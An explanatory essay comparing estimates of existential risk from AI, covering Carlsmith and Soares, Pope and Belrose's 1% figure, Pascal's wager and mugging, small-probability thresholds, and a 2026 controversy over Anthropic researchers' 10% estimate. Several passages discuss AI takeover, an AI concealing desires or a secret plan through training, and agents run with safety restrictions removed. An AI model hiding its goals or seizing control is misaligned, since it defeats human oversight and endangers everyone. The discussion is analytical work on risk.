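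Carlsmith and Soares start from different default outcomes, and better arithmetic can't settle which is right. Carlsmith assumes the world carries on unless a particular chain of events disrupts it, while Soares assumes it must solve a hard problem before a deadline. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks Carlsmith's framing leads people to underestimate the risk, and would rather ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. One commenter, titotal, objected that Soares's list also assumes something, namely that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, replied that in the game of Go only about a year separated the first AI victory over a professional from the last human victory over the best AI. Go is a limited comparison, because a program can practise it without laboratories, factories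 or money, and Carlsmith expects the need for these to constrain an AI seeking power.

Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how people would respond to a serious but survivable AI disaster. Carlsmith thinks a disaster that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation, and points to the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents. Soares expects the world to waste such a warning, as he thinks it wasted the pandemic, and doubts it would get one. He thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but too weak to cause an existential catastrophe.

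### Two attempts to calculate the risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay, tries to allow for uncertainty about each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's six steps. It asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk for their probability of each step, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The essay then repeated the multiplication 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step.

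Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or above. Their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product) was about 1.6%. The essay presents this as the best estimate of the community's view and concludes that people who worry about AI have been overestimating the risk.

A simpler example shows why there is a gap between 18.7% and 1.6%. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their geometric mean and median are both 9%, but their ordinary average is 25%. A product is high only if every number in it is high, so most combinations give a fairly low risk, and a few with very high risk account for most of the average.

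The 1.6% is a sound finding about what a typical combination of opinions implies, but it doesn't show that 18.7% is too high. The right summary for a personal probability is the ordinary average, which, with independent draws, equals the product of the average answers, apart from random variation. Mixing answers from different people also separates views that probably go together, since someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that failures would be hard to contain. When the respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

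In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff bases estimates on comparable past events instead of a chain of steps. The resulting priors, or starting probabilities to adjust for other evidence, range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070. Their averages fall between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on the method.

The estimate depends mostly on the choice of comparison. Known threats such as asteroids and supernovae give an average of about 0.005% over fifty years. A newly intelligent species such as humans drives an average of 6.7% of other species extinct over the same period. The highest figure, 67%, comes from the large animals that disappeared after people arrived. Past inventions that might have seemed threatening give 3.9%, but this number comes largely from a statistical assumption, since no invention has yet caused human extinction. Under Freitas-Groff's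 assumption, the probability for the next invention after *n* harmless ones is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or about 4.5% after ten, so counting more past inventions as threatening lowers the estimate.

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control, and got 5% to 60%. Existential risk should lie between the extinction figures and these, because it includes permanent disempowerment. Most of the comparisons don't support a probability of doom above 50%, so someone who expects catastrophe needs an argument that AGI differs from earlier threats. Such arguments exist, for example that AGI could plan and an asteroid can't, but they raise the same questions that Carlsmith and Soares disagree about.

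### The case for 1%

Pope and Belrose call AI catastrophe "a tail risk worth considering" and put its probability at 1%. They think AI will be easy to control because developers have far more access to an AI system than parents or teachers have to a child's brain. Developers can inspect and change every number inside the system, choose everything it sees, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Most people turn out fairly well even though society can shape them only from the outside, so Pope and Belrose expect developers' greater control over AI to work better. They also argue that an AI's secret plan to kill people would not easily survive training, because training would tend to dismantle the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something that improved performance.

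Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that developers can see every number in a language model without understanding how it works, and that explaining why it wrote "apple" rather than "banana" might still take decades. He adds that several of Pope and Belrose's arguments apply only to AI trained like today's language models. Humans keep learning as they think and can hide a desire for years, and an AI that worked more like a brain might do the same. If future AI resembles language models, he finds much of the optimism plausible, along with some of the pessimism. The leading systems in 2026 are still language models, which so far favours Pope and Belrose on this point.

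Byrnes's other objection doesn't depend on the type of AI. Even if there is an easy way to control AI, some people may not use it, whether because they are careless, want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, or think it wrong to build a mind that only obeys. He therefore considers a catastrophic takeover likely even if the technical problem is easy, though he says he is very uncertain whether careful developers could defend everyone else.

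This is a serious problem for an estimate as low as 1%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if control turns out to be hard or if some developers neglect it, and zero otherwise. A total of 1% then requires 95% confidence that control will be easy and that everyone who matters will use it. Pope and Belrose's technical arguments support the claim that control will be easy much better than the claim that everyone who matters will use it.

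## Pascal's wager and the dispute over the words "tail risk"

Pope and Belrose say that a 1% risk is worth considering. Others would say that 1% is reason enough for a major effort because so much is at stake. A common reply is that this argument is just Pascal's wager.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* lays out the payoffs. If God exists, a Christian gains eternal bliss and a non-Christian suffers eternal punishment. If God doesn't exist, the Christian has only wasted some hours on prayers and services. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Pascal made at least three such arguments, and the name usually refers to the last, in which an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however small the probability of getting the reward. *Pascal's Mugging*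 (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite reward with a huge finite threat. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can name a number of victims so large that even a tiny probability of their deaths outweighs everything else.

Yudkowsky was asking how an AI should reason. One formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so 20 more bits make it about a million times less probable. But a short description can specify a gigantic number. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. The stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each extra arrow adds very little to the description, so the number of lives grows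 much faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that multiplied the number of lives by the probability would obey anyone who told it such a story. Yudkowsky would not pay, and concluded that something was wrong with the rule, though he had no satisfactory replacement.

### Why Yudkowsky won't argue from small chances

People soon began using both names for any argument with high stakes. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the wager fails because the probability of any particular god is tiny and because other, equally improbable gods would punish the same belief, not because the stakes are high. He complained that when people hear about a large payoff, they think of Pascal's wager and assume the probability must be tiny without checking.

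His example was cryonics, freezing the dead so that future technology might revive them. A supporter mentions a thousand extra years of life. The listener thinks that such a large benefit would justify the attempt even if the chance of success were tiny, concludes that the chance is tiny, and stops thinking about it. Someone who says "even a small chance of extinction matters" invites the same mistake about AI.

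Pascal started with a probability of one half and then argued that the number made no difference. When a critic raised this, Yudkowsky replied that the wager would make far more sense at even odds, and that people consider it a fallacy because its defenders extended it to much lower probabilities. He most dislikes the claim that the probability doesn't matter, because it excuses the speaker from giving evidence.

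By 2013 Yudkowsky was telling people who worry about existential risk not to argue from tiny probabilities. One of his reasons was that anyone who plans a life around 1-in-10,000 chances of a huge benefit will almost certainly end up with nothing. He also thought that several technologies could decide humanity's future, so if one project had only a tiny chance of helping, another should have a larger one.

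He wanted sceptics to follow a matching rule and not understate probabilities. His example is a conversation from the 1930s that Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The physicist Leo Szilard had realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and wanted Enrico Fermi to take it seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

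This sounds like a good argument for acting on tail risks, but Yudkowsky thinks 10% was too low, because nothing in known physics counted against a chain reaction. He suspects that Fermi would have said 1% if he had expected Rabi's answer. Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended Fermi, pointing out that a chain reaction requires fission to release neutrons, which nobody had yet observed, and that natural uranium doesn't explode on its own. If they are right, 10% was a fair estimate of something that then happened, and Rabi responded to it correctly.

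When a reader asked whether 10% counts as a Pascalian probability, Yudkowsky said it doesn't. He was usually willing to ignore a one-time chance of 0.1%, but he thought 10% was much too high to ignore in a major decision. Even so, he would be uncomfortable building his life around a 10% chance. His own work on AI doesn't depend on a chance that small, because he expects catastrophe.

### One-in-a-million risks

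Gregory Lewis, who also works on existential risk, would set the threshold for calling a probability Pascalian much lower. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, he points out that people routinely guard against risks far below 0.1% and think it prudent. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at less than one in a million per flight. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each takeoff. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of an impact is around one in a million per century, or lower.

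Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk as Pascalian if its probability is one in a million or more. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* sets a higher threshold, at about 1 in 10,000. Pope and Belrose's estimate of 1% is a hundred times that threshold.

Whether a risk falls below a fixed threshold depends on how people divide it up. Lewis estimates very roughly that crossing a British road once without looking carries an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignored all risks below 1 in 100,000 would see no reason to look. But if they crossed that way once a day for 80 years, their chance of at least one serious injury would be about 20%.

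A weakness of the comparison with aviation is that engineers have long records of engine failures, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. One commenter suggested to Lewis that acting on small probabilities is fine if they rest on good evidence, but Pascalian if people have more or less made them up. Lewis preferred to include this doubt in the estimate. Someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish can lower their estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and should then act on the lower number. A 10% estimate cut by a factor of 100 is 0.1%, which is still a thousand times Lewis's threshold.

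That seems to me a good reason not to ignore the risk, but it doesn't show how much to do about it. Airlines, for example, train pilots for engine failure and keep flying. Whether to slow AI development, and by how much, depends on the downsides of slowing and on whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

### Whether one person can change the outcome

Supporters of AI safety work often say that it can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. In April 2026 an effective altruist explained why this reply fails. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over your wallet prevents it is close to zero, so you should refuse. Similarly, a p(doom) of 50% doesn't show that a particular donation or career is worthwhile.

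Years earlier, a reader had raised a similar worry with Yudkowsky, asking whether donating $100 to MIRI was a Pascal's wager because $100 could change so little. He answered that when a large effort either succeeds or fails, each contributor always accounts for only a tiny share of the probability of success. The comparison to Pascal's wager would apply only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of succeeding.

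Suppose, for example, that $100 billion of safety work would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that every dollar helps equally. A $100 donation then lowers the risk by one in ten billion. That is 10,000 times smaller than Lewis's threshold, but with eight billion people alive it saves 0.8 lives in expectation. Voting is similar, since one vote rarely decides an election but millions of votes do. The stranger's offer is different because handing over a million wallets would do no more good than handing over one. The reader was persuaded and gave MIRI the $100.

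These two arguments are compatible. The useful number is how much a realistic joint effort would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Joint efforts can also backfire. A commenter on the 2026 argument noted that many people in AI safety think some respected projects make catastrophe more likely, but disagree about which ones. This is close to the problem of rival gods, because the same action might reduce the risk or increase it. Determining which requires evidence about the particular project.

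The comparison to Pascal's mugging is also awkward for people who are nearly certain of doom. In a 2022 exchange about MIRI's growing pessimism, one critic said the comparison had been unfair but would become fair if the chance of averting catastrophe was now minute. The critic put the limit for this kind of decision at around 1 in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance of success was above 1%. Soares's estimate of an over 90% chance of doom is compatible with a chance of success above 1%. An estimate of 99.99%, like Yampolskiy's, leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance of survival for any reason, so all present efforts together have at most that chance of making the difference.

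### Does "tail risk" say too little or too much?

People who expect catastrophe object that "tail risk" misstates their view. One participant recalled others describing existential risk as a small probability of a very bad outcome when the actual argument was that the probability was large. These critics worry that officials who hear "tail risk" will treat AI like an asteroid impact, as something for a few specialists to watch. The most direct accusation came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes posts in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

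Coxon's evidence comes from private conversations, which outsiders can't check. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported part of it by writing that more senior employees are more concerned. But Amodei had already made his 25% estimate public, so at least one chief executive was not using cautious language to hide his concern.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of likely doom, or even of a 10% chance, goes too far. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it makes guesses look like knowledge, and van Erven objects that it distracts from present harms. Guesswork is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, including low ones such as Pope and Belrose's 1%, which is also a guess. Someone who rejects all the numbers has no basis for calling the risk a tail. As for distraction, Grace's survey suggests that researchers can worry about false information and extinction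 at once, although newspapers and legislatures have limited time.

Some writers think the size of the probability hardly matters. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* uses Pascal's reasoning to discuss whether AI is too dangerous to create. Any probability of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain, so the argument applies to any risk plausible enough to consider. This condition is meant to exclude far-fetched dangers, such as a particle collider producing a black hole that swallows the Earth.

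I don't think this version works. Once a risk passes the threshold, probabilities of 0.1% and 90% lead to the same decision, so evidence about how dangerous AI is stops mattering. The rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager also applies. If AI could prevent some other cause of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, then refusing to build it also risks an infinite loss. Rabi's remark to Fermi and Lewis's examples from aviation make a better case for acting on a tail risk, because they require only ordinary, finite stakes and a probability that people would take seriously in other areas.

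### Coxon, Hubinger and the 10% figure

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

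Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at more than 10% within ten years. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to continue building. By 13 September, Coxon's thread had 169 million views.

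Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models low. This is consistent with his estimate, because he is concerned about later systems that might improve themselves until they become an existential threat. Maxwell's opening sentence gives the estimate as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but the post quoted further down gives it as more than 10%, without that condition. The condition could lead a reader to suppose that Hubinger thinks the real risk is lower because somebody will add the safeguards.

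Nolan compares the figure to the 10% median for losing control of AI in Grace's 2022 survey. The numbers match, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it is about everyone dying within a decade, while the survey question didn't require extinction or set a deadline. His claim still isn't a forecast of extinction, since someone who says "more than 10%" may well think survival is more likely. That was easy to miss beside the words "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

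Axios reported that many people read the post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics also suspected AI companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Commercial motives are a reason to be cautious about what employees say, but they explain this episode poorly. Coxon had just quit and was urging other researchers to consider their position. Academics with no commercial stake had given similar figures in surveys, and even a self-interested warning may be accurate.

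In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport read the statements as something close to a confession that employees of an American company were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Newport doesn't share that belief. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and with their safety restrictions removed. He wants companies to stop developing those agents, which he expects would cost them almost no revenue. He supports action despite rejecting the estimate because he thinks an AI system can do enormous harm without being superintelligent.

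Others took the number at face value. Axios' writers had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. They thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but admitted that the warnings were vague and impossible to validate. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence, Maxwell reports, and US Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for colleagues.

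Axios suggested that people inside a lab can use "10%" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, while to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Uncertainty doesn't make the number less alarming. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should act as if it were 10%, and aviation regulators would reject an airplane with even a 1% chance of catastrophe.
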